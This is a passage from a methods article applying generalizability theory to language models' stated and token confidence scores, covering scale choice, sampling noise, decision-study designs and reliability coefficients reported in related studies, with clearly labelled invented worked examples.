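Even without saturation, the limits at 0 and 1 affect the variance components. Suppose noise moves a model's confidence up or down by 0.5 in log-odds. A score of 50% would then range from 38% to 62%, a score of 95% from 92% to 97%, and a score of 99% only from 98.4% to 99.4%. On the raw scale, questions answered with high confidence look more stable, although the noise in log-odds is the same. Differences between questions also shrink near the limits.

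The choice of scale therefore changes the shares of variance. In the invented example below, the scores for both questions are 10 points higher with template A than with template B.

| | Template A | Template B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube, probability | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Treaty, probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Danube, log-odds | 4.60 | 2.09 | 2.50 |
| Treaty, log-odds | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

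In probabilities, the template has the same effect on both questions, so there is no interaction. In log-odds, its effect on the Danube question is six times as large. With two questions and two templates, and writing D for the difference between the two questions' averages, E for the difference between the two templates' averages and I for the difference between the template's two effects, the mean squares give

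σ²(it) = I²/4

σ²(i) = (D² − I²/4) / 2

σ²(t) = (E² − I²/4) / 2

Here σ²(it) includes any sampling noise. In probabilities, D is 0.39, E is 0.10 and I is 0. In log-odds, D is 3.14, E is 1.45 and I is 2.10. The interaction therefore accounts for none of the variance in probabilities and 18% of the variance in log-odds.

If template A leads the model to write 100 instead of 99 for the Danube question, the variance shares barely change on the probability scale. But the log-odds of 1 is infinite, so to use the log-odds scale, the researcher has to replace the 1 with a slightly smaller number, a step known as *clipping*.

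| Analysis | Question | Template | Question by template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, score of 99 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Log-odds, score of 99 | 73% | 8% | 18% |
| Log-odds, 100 clipped to 0.995 | 66% | 8% | 25% |
| Log-odds, 100 clipped to 0.999 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| Log-odds, 100 clipped to 0.9999 | 42% | 7% | 51% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Changing only the clipping value can double the interaction's share of the variance. A value of 0.995 is somewhat justified when replies are whole-number percentages, because it is the lowest probability that rounds to 100. But if a model writes mostly multiples of five, a reply of 100 might cover everything from 0.975 upwards, and no clipping value can recover how confident the model was within that range.

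The choice of scale can also affect results from real data. When Messing analysed the MMLU answers on a log-odds scale, the share of variance due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, though questions remained the largest source.

The better scale depends on what the scores are for. On the log-odds scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. That makes sense for someone who needs to distinguish an error rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. It makes less sense if the model writes 99 or 100 out of habit, because the analysis then gives the most weight to differences that mean little. Token probabilities vary continuously, so log-odds suit token confidence better than stated confidence. For stated confidence, reporting both scales, with at least two clipping values, is safest. If the conclusions depend on the clipping value, the data do not support a firm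 estimate.

### Ordinal and beta models

An *ordinal model* avoids clipping by using only the order of the replies. It assumes that a continuous, unobserved score lies behind each reply:

η = μ + ν(i) + ν(t) + ν(it) + ε

The model under study writes "very likely", for instance, when η falls between two cut-points. The analysis estimates these cut-points together with the variance components. Similarly, a numerical reply of 100 means only that η was above the highest cut-point, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how far above. The steps from 90 to 95 and from 95 to 100 need not be equal on the η scale.

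This also makes formats easier to compare, because each can have its own cut-points on the same underlying scale. The researcher does not have to decide in advance which percentage "fairly confident" corresponds to. But the comparison assumes that the formats differ only in their cut-points and in the effects the model includes. The unit of η is arbitrary, so software usually fixes the variance of ε, at about 3.29 in the logistic version, and expresses the other components relative to it. Those components cannot be compared directly with components computed from raw scores.

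An ordinal model cannot make up for saturated data. If 97% of the replies are in the top category, almost all the information about η comes from the remaining 3%, and the estimates depend largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

A *beta model* keeps the numerical values but builds in the limits. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers only the values between 0 and 1. The effects of questions and templates add up to the log-odds of the mean, m, and the variance around it is

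variance = m(1 − m) / (1 + φ)

where φ is a precision that the analysis estimates. If φ is 19, the standard deviation is 0.11 at a mean of 0.50, but 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.02 at 0.99. The model therefore expects less noise near the limits and does not mistake it for greater stability.

The ordinary beta model cannot produce scores of exactly 0 or 1. An extended version adds separate probabilities for these two values, but a prompt template can then affect both how often the language model writes 100 and what it writes otherwise, leaving two sets of variance components to interpret. The beta model's smooth curve also fits poorly when a language model uses only 15 to 28 different numbers. An ordinal model is usually better for stated confidence, and a beta model for token confidence.

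### Error for each question separately

The variance model of the earlier sections uses one set of error components for all questions. This gives the average error, which may be wrong for nearly every individual question. In another invented example, four templates produce these scores:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
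| Treaty | 0.80, 0.50, 0.65, 0.30 | 0.563 | 0.214 | 0.107 |

Averaging the two variances gives a standard error of 0.076 for both questions, which is nearly 12 times too large for the Danube question and too small for the treaty question. A user who wants to know whether the treaty answer is above 50% needs that question's own standard error.

Educational testing has the same problem. Gui cites American testing standards that require standard errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the error is constant. In Gui's study of automated essay marking, the index of dependability, which counts shifts in the level of the scores as error, fell from 0.88 for essays with the most predictable vocabulary to 0.84 for those with the least predictable. The difference was small, but the second group needed more scoring conditions to reach the same dependability.

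Four templates give a very imprecise estimate of one question's error, however. With three degrees of freedom and normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. One remedy is to group similar questions and estimate the error within each group, as Gui did with essays. The groups should be based on something other than the confidence scores, such as topic or length. Otherwise, a question that got a high score by chance will be grouped with apparently stable questions.

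Another remedy is a hierarchical model, which gives each question its own error variance but assumes that these variances come from a common distribution. This pulls extreme estimates towards the typical value. It matters most for questions that get 100 under every template, because their estimated error is zero. Even if a quarter of all admissible templates would produce a much lower score, four randomly chosen templates have a 32% chance of including none of them.

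## Random variation between samples from one prompt

A model can give a confidence of 95 on one run and 80 on the next, even when the question, answer, template and format stay the same. The program that generates the text picks each token using a random number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. A new seed can change which tokens the program picks, but not the probabilities for the first token, which depend only on the model and the prompt.

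If the model gives its confidence straight after the prompt, each run is a draw from a fixed distribution of numbers. Researchers with access to the token probabilities can compute that distribution without sampling. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes the calculation for whole percentages. It takes the model's raw scores for the 101 tokens from 0 to 100, at the point where the confidence should appear, and converts them into probabilities. Researchers can then calculate the mean and variance from these probabilities.

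### What temperature zero hides

Suppose that a model can give only three numbers for the Danube answer, with these invented probabilities under three templates:

| Template | P(95) | P(80) | P(50) | Mean | Standard deviation | Reply at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 81.5 | 17.0 | 95 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 81.5 | 14.9 | 80 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 93.5 | 4.5 | 95 |

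For template A, the calculation is

mean = 0.50 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 50 = 81.5

variance = 0.50 × 13.5² + 0.30 × 1.5² + 0.20 × 31.5² = 290.25

At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Template A then returns 95 every time, which looks perfectly repeatable, but the model still gives lower numbers a combined probability of one half.

Temperature zero also distorts comparisons between templates. A and B have the same mean, but their replies at temperature zero are 15 points apart. A and C give the same reply, although their means differ by 12 points. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes that when language models grade text, two distributions can likewise have the same most likely score but different means. Both Kumaran and Xia et al. turned off random sampling, so their results on wording and format describe the models' most likely replies, which may be more or less sensitive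 to the prompt than the averages.

A lower temperature above zero changes the mean too. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the mean for template A from 81.5 to 86.7. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, of the usual ways to reduce this noise, only averaging over runs and fixing the seed preserve the mean. But a fixed seed gives the same draw every time, which for template A could be 50.

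### Another answer or another chain of reasoning

Measuring the token confidence of a fixed answer in a fixed context, as in the experiments by Kim and Kang, involves no random draw, so a second run can differ only through differences in how the computer rounds the results of arithmetic. The rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is processing. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, note that this can make replies vary even at temperature zero. A tiny difference can change the reply if two tokens are almost equally probable.

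Sampling affects token confidence if each run generates its own answer. The score then varies between runs even if the underlying probabilities stay the same, just as it does when the answer changes between templates. Scoring the same answer on every run removes this variation.

Sampling can also change the reasoning that comes before the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model typically commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens that follow. Suppose a model answers the same prompt 100 times. In 80 runs its reasoning concludes "yes", and it then gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. In the other 20 its reasoning concludes "no", and it then gives "yes" a probability of 0.01. If the researcher records the probability of whichever answer each run gave, token confidence is always 0.99 and seems perfectly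 stable. The probability of "yes" across all 100 runs, however, has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.39.

Holding the answer fixed therefore removes variation between runs in a model that answers immediately, but exposes it in a model that reasons first. For a model that reasons first, a single run is weak evidence of how confident the model is before it reasons.

### Questions, prompts and runs

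The *law of total variance* splits the variance of a score into the variance between group averages and the average variance within groups. Wang uses it to separate differences between questions from differences between predictions on the same question. Wang's second term can include changes in prompt formatting as well as random sampling. Splitting it again gives three terms for a score X on question i, prompt t and run r:

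Var(X) = Var over i of E[X | i]

  + average over i of Var over t of E[X | i, t]

  + average over i and t of Var over r of (X | i, t)

E means the average over everything not listed after the bar. The top line is the variance between questions, the middle line the variance between prompts within a question, and the bottom line the variance between runs within a prompt. In the invented one-format study, these are 1.40, 0.60 and 0.30 in squared log-odds, or 61%, 26% and 13% of the total. The 0.60 is the sum of the template's main effect (0.15) and its interaction with the question (0.45).

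*Brittlebench* ran each prompt once, so its estimates of the share of variance due to prompts also include random variation between samples and are upper bounds. These estimates are about half of the variance in correctness for most of its open models and more than 25% for its commercial ones.

Random sampling alone could produce a large share of this kind, because single right or wrong answers vary by chance even if the prompt has no effect. But *Brittlebench* ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, so sampling explains little of that model's share. Still, a small change in the prompt can switch the most likely answer while barely changing the probabilities, as with templates A and B, so the share could be smaller for correctness averaged over many runs.

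Separating the terms requires at least two runs of each prompt, each as a new request. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a sequence of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that their answer probabilities drifted before settling. In such a sequence, earlier answers become part of the context for later ones, so the prompt changes.

### How large the run component is

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) report one of the smallest run components, with differences between runs accounting for about 4% of the variance. They asked GPT-5.4 to play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They sent each of 6,075 prompts three times.

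*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) gives a more direct comparison because it asked for stated confidence repeatedly, putting the same 10,000 reasoning questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in six rounds. The difference between two rounds contains the noise from both, so the run variance is half the variance of the difference. The two lower rows below apply this calculation to the four rounds from December 2024.

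| Score | Typical noise between runs (points) | Standard deviation of all scores (points) | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism forecasts, GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 4% |
| Stated confidence, GPT-4o | 2.1 | 5.8 | 13% |
| Stated confidence, GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 39% |

The optimism forecasts have the most noise in points but the smallest run share, because they differ so much from one prompt to another. The stated confidences were saturated, averaging about 94%, so they differed little between questions, which made their run share larger.

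Three other features of the study keep the 4% from carrying over to confidence. The model forecast an executive's optimism, not the probability that its own answer was correct. Most of the prompts also included the executive's earlier ratings, which showed roughly where that person's answers usually fell. Without this history, the forecasts within a quarter differed much less, so the same noise would have made up a larger share of the variance. The study also used only one prompt design, so it has no prompt component.

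Some of the noise in the figures for stated confidence comes from changed answers, because the models answered each question again in every round. The six answers were either all correct or all incorrect on 88% of questions for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4o. All six rounds also used the same prompt, so the variance between questions includes any effects specific to that prompt.

The date of a run may also matter. For GPT-4o, the December rounds differed less from each other than from the first round or the one in February 2025. Comparing rounds from different periods raises the share of variance that appears to come from runs from about 13% to between 19% and 25%. Graham and colleagues warn that a company can change the model behind a name without notice, so the same prompts may give different numbers later. To measure sampling noise, researchers should therefore collect their runs close together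 or treat the date as a separate facet.

#### Creative tasks

Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and generated 100 replies for each combination of model and prompt. An automated system scored how original the ideas were, and a program counted them.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
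| Model by prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Run | 11% | 34% |

These shares include differences between models, which would be absent from a study of one model's confidence. Without the model's main effect, runs account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% in the number of ideas. The study used only one task, so it has no question component, and adding one could lower both figures. Open-ended tasks also allow varied replies. Some prompts added an example or a creative persona, so the prompt component is hard to compare with one based on rewordings.

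Even within one study, the share of variance due to runs depends strongly on what the researcher measures. In a more extreme case, *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders reacting to each European Central Bank press conference, and measured how much their forecasts disagreed. A single run had a reliability of 0.1 to 0.5, so at least half the variance came from sampling. These reliabilities are overestimates, because the variance between conferences used to calculate them still includes noise left in the ten-run averages.

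Different studies may also report shares for different numbers of runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a median run share of 6.4% in tests of whether models' code works, but this is for scores averaged over five runs. The same data imply a share of about 25% for a single run.

### Models that reason before giving a confidence

When a model reasons before stating its confidence, changing the random seed can change the whole argument behind that number. The distribution of numbers at the end of one chain of reasoning captures only the variation that remains once that reasoning is fixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that models grading text often had narrower score distributions after reasoning. Even when the distribution is narrow, another chain could still lead to a different score.

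Damani and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

They then took 16 samples per question in two ways. In one, they kept the reasoning and answer fixed and had the model generate only a new analysis and confidence. In the other, the model started again from the question. The confidences varied noticeably more when the model started again. With the reasoning and answer fixed, they still varied, but only a little for most questions, and averaging over several analyses improved the scores only modestly.

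The extra variation from starting again may arise because the model reaches a different answer or because it reaches the same answer by different reasoning. Comparing only the runs that agree on the answer would separate these two sources. Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in different answers were consistent by adding up its average confidence in each distinct answer to a question. The totals were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often exceeded 1 on other kinds, so the model was sometimes too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

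These results come from a small model with special training, and they describe the spread within questions without giving the share of variance that comes from repeated runs. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from repeated forecasts of real events. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on 50 questions from a prediction market. The final probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with a smaller version. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), forecasts from a system built on Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.06 on average between two seeds, even though each forecast was already the median of five samples. Both systems also gather or select evidence, so their noise includes differences in that evidence.

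The same temperature can also produce very different amounts of variation in different models. *CogGym* (2026) sampled models repeatedly at a temperature of 1 on questions from experiments on human cognition. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as the human participants' answers, while Claude Opus's varied 10% as much. A run component estimated for one model is therefore a poor estimate of another's, even at the same temperature.

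## How many prompts and samples a dependable score needs

Each extra call to a model takes time and money, whether it repeats a prompt, rewords it or asks for a different answer format. A D study predicts from the estimated variance components how much each kind of call would improve the scores.

The example is the invented study with several answer formats. The table lists its variance components in squared log-odds. Averaging over more conditions divides each error component by the number in the third column.

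| Component | Variance | Divided by the number of | Disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.00 | (not an error) | |
| Question by format | 0.40 | Formats | Ranking and level |
| Question by template | 0.30 | Templates | Ranking and level |
| Three-way | 0.15 | Template-format pairs | Ranking and level |
| Run | 0.30 | Calls | Ranking and level |
| Format | 0.20 | Formats | Level only |
| Template | 0.10 | Templates | Level only |
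| Template by format | 0.05 | Template-format pairs | Level only |

### Relative and absolute error

Suppose the Danube question has a universe score of 2.0 in log-odds but averages only 1.5 over the prompts in a study. Its *absolute error* is the study average minus the universe score, or −0.5. Some of this error may be harmless when comparing questions. If the same prompts lowered the average over all questions by 0.4, the Danube question fell only 0.1 more than the average. Its *relative error* is −0.1, the error that remains after removing the shift common to all questions.

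With n(t) templates, each used in n(f) formats, and n(r) runs of every prompt, the variances of the relative error δ and the absolute error Δ are

σ²(δ) = σ²(it)/n(t) + σ²(if)/n(f) + σ²(itf)/[n(t)n(f)] + σ²(ε)/[n(t)n(f)n(r)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/n(t) + σ²(f)/n(f) + σ²(tf)/[n(t)n(f)]

The generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability compare these errors with the variance between questions:

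Eρ² = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(Δ)]

NCME describes Eρ² as the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. If a researcher repeated the whole procedure with new templates and formats, the two sets of scores would also correlate at roughly Eρ². Φ cannot exceed Eρ² because the absolute error includes all of the relative error.

Someone who checks the least confident answers first needs a high Eρ², but acting on every answer above 80% requires a high Φ. This distinction assumes that every question gets the same prompts. If a thousand users each word their own request, a wording that raises confidence does so only for the questions that got it, which distorts the ranking too. The relative error then equals the absolute error, so Φ is the right coefficient for both purposes.

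### Different ways to use ten calls

For a single call, every divisor is 1:

σ²(δ) = 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.15, so Eρ² = 1.00/2.15 = 0.47

σ²(Δ) = 1.15 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.50, so Φ = 1.00/2.50 = 0.40

If the effects follow normal distributions, an Eρ² of 0.47 means that one call per question puts two randomly chosen questions in the right order about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

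Repeating the same prompt ten times reduces only the run component, from 0.30 to 0.03. Eρ² rises to 0.53, and the share of pairs in the right order rises to 76%. Even unlimited runs would raise Eρ² only to 0.54, because every run shares the same interactions between the question and that one template and format.

Suppose the researcher instead uses five templates in each of two formats, with one run of each prompt. This also takes ten calls, but now

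σ²(δ) = 0.30/5 + 0.40/2 + 0.15/10 + 0.30/10 = 0.305

σ²(Δ) = 0.305 + 0.10/5 + 0.20/2 + 0.05/10 = 0.43

Eρ² is 0.77, Φ is 0.70, and about 84% of pairs are ranked correctly. The estimate of the score's level also becomes more precise. For a question with a universe score of 73%, the range within one standard error is 44% to 90% after a single call and 59% to 84% after these ten.

| Design | Calls | Eρ² | Φ |
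|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Ten runs of one prompt | 10 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ten templates in one format | 10 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Five templates, each in two formats | 10 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Two formats, each with its own five templates | 10 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Five formats, each with its own template | 5 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Ten templates in one format give a less dependable score than five templates in two formats because adding templates does not reduce the question-by-format component, the largest source of error here. With a single format, Eρ² cannot exceed 1.00/1.40, or 0.71, however many templates the researcher writes.

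Giving each format its own templates is slightly better than reusing the same ones, because ten calls then sample ten templates instead of five. NCME reports a similar gain for an essay test, where using different raters for each task raises Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.76 and Φ from 0.68 to 0.71. The G study should still be crossed.

By the same reasoning, changing everything on every call should help further. In the example, five calls in five formats score 0.81, higher than every ten-call design in the table. This result assumes that all formats are equally noisy and that the researcher can convert them to a common scale without error. A single answer-or-pass choice carries much less information than a percentage, so a real study with five formats would probably score lower.

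### Restricting the claim to one format

If the researcher wants to generalize only to prompts in the 0-to-100 format, the question-by-format component counts as universe-score variance instead of error. For a single call,

Eρ² = (1.00 + 0.40) / (1.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.30) = 1.40/2.15 = 0.65

The coefficient has risen from 0.47 to 0.65 because the claim is narrower. The model wrote the same numbers, so the measurement is no better than before. The denominator is still 2.15, and only the numerator has changed. One call estimates a question's average within this format with a coefficient of 0.65, but it still estimates the average across formats with a coefficient of 0.47.

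More data can widen the gap between the narrow and broad claims. Ten templates in the one format give 0.95 for the narrow claim but, as the table shows, only 0.68 for the broad one. Reporting the 0.95 without naming the format would badly mislead readers about what to expect from verbal labels.

Fixing the template too narrows the claim further. Only the run component then counts as error, and a single call has a coefficient of 1.85/2.15, or 0.86. Running one prompt twice on all the questions and correlating the results would give the same figure. The equivalent in school testing is test-retest reliability, the correlation between two sittings of the same test. According to NCME, it is almost always at least as high as the correlation between sittings of two different forms of the test, because differences between forms don't count as error when the form is fixed.

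The narrow claim is enough for an application that always asks for a number from 0 to 100. NCME gives the example of an investigator who is interested only in the three writing tasks on the test. Treating those tasks as fixed raises Eρ² from 0.74 to 0.88, but the result then does not cover how well the pupils would write on a fourth task.

### Full decompositions of other model outputs

Researchers have run G studies and D studies on several other language model outputs. The objects of measurement differ between studies, so the coefficients below are not comparable with one another.

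| Study | Object of measurement | Eρ² for one measurement | Eρ² after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noël | Four models, scored from their internal activity | 0.018 | 0.257 (36 pairs of framings) |
| *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* | A model's profile of preferences | 0.051 | 0.348 (5 instruments, 5 repetitions) |
| *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* | People under assessment | 0.37 | 0.85 (11 models, 5 wordings, 3 formats) |
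| *Measured or Real?* | Questions put to one model | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.98 (32 configurations) |

#### Scores from internal activity

Noël's study measured how well a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Differences between the four models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the framing. This interaction was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items.

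With one pair of framings, adding test items can therefore raise Eρ² only from 0.018 to 0.021, no matter how many are added. Adding framings instead, with the same number of items, could raise it to as much as 0.541. The number of items sets that limit, so a study with many framings would also benefit from more items.

Noël calculates that about nine framings would give an Eρ² of 0.80, a conventional target in testing, but this assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores do. Each of those scores came from one framing, and they spanned 0.102 across the four models, whereas the models' averages over all 36 pairs spanned only 0.023. In a second family, whose models differed more from each other, the number of framings calculated from the measured variance components was ten. Across these two families and a third, Eρ² for a single measurement ranged from 0.012 to 0.263.

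The study also shows how narrowing a claim can raise the coefficient. Published descriptions of the method leave some choices open, such as which layers to include and how to treat blank tokens. Noël computed the score in 12 ways that fit the description. The coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation held fixed, but only 0.041 when the claim had to hold across implementations. Token confidence involves similar choices, such as whether to average over an answer's tokens and whether to rescale the probabilities of the valid options, so these could also be a facet.

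#### Preferences

The object of measurement in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* is a model's profile over 15 outcomes, so the signal is the interaction of model and outcome. The coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²(mo) / [σ²(mo) + σ²(mio)/n(i) + σ²(ε)/(n(i)n(r))]

where m stands for model, o for outcome and i for instrument. With five instruments and five repetitions of each, this is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

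Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516 with the same total number of scores. By the same formula, using 25 instruments once each would give 0.57 with as many scores as the study collected. Reaching 0.80 with five repetitions would take about 38 instruments.

This projection assumes that the five instruments are independent draws from a large set, which is doubtful. Asking models to choose between two outcomes and asking them to predict that choice gave outcome profiles that correlated at 0.99. Two scales that graded the outcomes' intensity correlated at 0.86, but forced choice and the intensity scales hardly agreed. Thirty-eight variations on forced choice would therefore not reach the projected dependability.

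The coefficient also varied by outcome when the study analysed each outcome separately, with the model as the object of measurement. It was 0.894 for keeping or losing human oversight and zero for four other outcomes. An average over outcomes would not have shown this difference. Confidence scores could likewise be dependable on some topics, such as geography, and undependable on others, such as law.

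#### Depression ratings

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* takes the people interviewed as the object of measurement and the total of eight symptom ratings as the score. A single model, wording and answer format gives an Eρ² of 0.37 but a Φ of only 0.11. These figures average over two versions of the transcript, one with only the participant's words and one with the whole conversation. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raises Eρ² to 0.85 and Φ to 0.55.

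Φ is much lower because some models give everyone higher ratings than others do. Differences between models' average ratings account for 30.0% of the variance, compared with 10.5% for stable differences between people. An average over many models can therefore rank people well but still rate the whole group too high or too low.

Known outcomes can correct such shifts. Each participant had also answered a depression questionnaire, and the study used the answers of 40 participants to reset the threshold for a positive screen. Among combinations of model and prompt that ranked people reasonably well, the chance that two combinations would disagree about a participant fell from 40% to 20%, and accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in the rankings, which resetting a threshold doesn't change.

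The same remedy should work for confidence. A researcher can use a few dozen questions with known answers to check whether a template's scores are generally too high, and correct them if so. This would bring Φ closer to Eρ². Raising Eρ² would still take more templates or formats.

The published components also allow a rough estimate for one fixed model, which is closer to the case of confidence scores. The interaction of person and model then counts as part of the universe score, so the coefficients for one wording and format rise from 0.37 and 0.11 to about 0.66 and 0.28. Eρ² would rise to 0.74 with five wordings in one format, and to 0.80 with one wording in three formats. Changing the format (digits, letters, or letters in reverse order) reordered people more than changing the wording did, even though some wordings changed the task, for instance by telling the model to ignore symptoms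 that nobody had mentioned.

#### Question difficulty

*Measured or Real?* most closely resembles a confidence study in design, although it scores whether answers are correct. On the main set of science questions, the coefficient for a single prompt configuration was at most 0.65 for all 15 models. Averaging over 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for each of the 13 models that scored above chance.

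If the configurations are interchangeable, the coefficient for K of them follows from the coefficient for one, ρ(1), by the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρ(K) = Kρ(1) / [1 + (K − 1)ρ(1)]

At the top of the range, where ρ(1) is 0.65, three configurations are enough to reach 0.80. The least reliable model above chance had a ρ(1) of 0.15 and would need 23. The two models near chance had a ρ(1) of about 0.04, and even 32 configurations brought them only to about 0.55. Such models mostly guess, so their right answers are weak evidence of which questions are hard.

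However, the configurations were not entirely interchangeable. Half included two worked examples, which lowered one model's accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%. *Measured or Real?* pools results with and without examples here only to show how much averaging helps, and would normally report them separately.

### What these studies suggest for confidence

Confidence scores may be more reliable than right and wrong answers, since a new template can change a model's answer while barely changing its confidence in any given answer. But the answers in *Measured or Real?* were generated without random sampling, which stated confidence often involves. Saturation also leaves little variance between questions. It is hard to guess which effect would dominate.

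The coefficients do not carry over to other studies, because each one depends on how much the measured objects differ. Noël compared four models from one family, which differ little. Questions that range from trivial to nearly impossible differ much more, so even two studies of the same model's confidence could get different coefficients if they used different questions. The error components are probably a safer guide to a new set of questions than the coefficient, though interactions can change with the questions too.

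The studies agree that collecting more of whatever is easiest to collect may achieve little. Extra test items added almost nothing to the dependability of the scores from internal activity, and extra repetitions added little to that of the preference profiles. The studies disagree about which facet matters most. Using five wordings of the depression prompt raised Eρ² only from 0.37 to 0.42, while different framings completely changed the ranking of models in Noël's study. For confidence, format is the first facet to investigate, because Kumaran found weak correlations between numbers and verbal labels. A pilot G study with 50 questions, a few formats and several templates per format would show whether the question-by-format component is as large as those correlations suggest.

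### How uncertain a coefficient is

A coefficient from a G study is itself an estimate, and sometimes a very poor one. The one in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, also moved a great deal when the analysis changed:

| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.58 | 0 to 0.87 |
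| Data before exclusions | 0.00 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, six models | 0.37 | 0 to 0.89 |

Five or six models are too few to estimate how much models differ in general. In 18.4% of the resampled sets of five models, the coefficient exceeded 0.70, a level many researchers would consider acceptable. According to the study, its data do not justify using a combined safety score to decide whether to deploy a model.

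This uncertainty carries over to a D study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* projects a coefficient of 0.51 if the design grows from four scaffolds and four benchmarks to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. The projection depends on the estimated variance between models. If the true variance between models were zero, the coefficient would be zero with any number of benchmarks.

The estimate of 38 instruments in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* is just as fragile, because the number required is inversely proportional to the model-by-outcome component. The study gives no interval for its coefficient of 0.348, but its mean squares have 56 and 224 degrees of freedom, which imply a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.58 if the effects are normally distributed. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 could then take as few as 15 instruments or more than 500.

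Confidence studies have an advantage here because questions are much easier to add than models. In the invented one-format study of 50 questions, the average of a question's 20 scores has an Eρ² of 0.92 for claims about that format, with a 95% interval of only about 0.87 to 0.95.

The corresponding Φ of 0.89 is much less certain because it includes the template component, which was estimated from only four templates. Φ ranges from 0.67 to 0.91 when that component varies over its 95% interval and the other components are held at their estimates.

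## Whether stated and token confidence share a stable part

If a model's stated and token confidence both reflect one credence, questions with a high universe score on one measure should also have a high one on the other. Single scores could still correlate weakly because each contains error, so a weak observed correlation has to be compared with the highest correlation those errors would allow.

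### Two universe scores for each question

Treating stated and token confidence as two conditions of another facet, "measure", would assume that they measure the same thing, which is what needs testing. The analysis would give each question a single universe score, averaged over both measures, and count any difference between them as error.

The analysis would also count differences in spread as disagreement. Suppose the questions' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2 in token confidence and 0.5 in stated confidence, and correlate perfectly. Their covariance is 1 and their average variance is 2.125. The analysis would give a question component of 1 and a question-by-measure interaction of 1.125, although both measures rank the questions identically.

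*Multivariate generalizability theory* avoids this by giving each question a separate universe score on each measure. It estimates variance components for each measure and *covariance components* between the measures. According to Brennan (2001), Cronbach and colleagues regarded the multivariate theory as the main new contribution of their work. *Applying multivariate generalizability theory to psychological assessments* (2023) notes, however, that psychologists have rarely used it.

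With S for stated and T for token confidence, the correlation between universe scores is

ρ(i) = σ(ST)(i) / √[σ²(S)(i) × σ²(T)(i)]

where σ(ST)(i) is the covariance component for questions. In this invented example, a researcher uses the same templates for both measures:

| Source | Variance of stated confidence | Variance of token confidence | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
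| Question by template, with residual | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The universe scores correlate at 0.90/√(1.00 × 2.25), or 0.60. The covariance of 0.35 means that when a template raises stated confidence on a particular question, it tends to raise token confidence on that question too.

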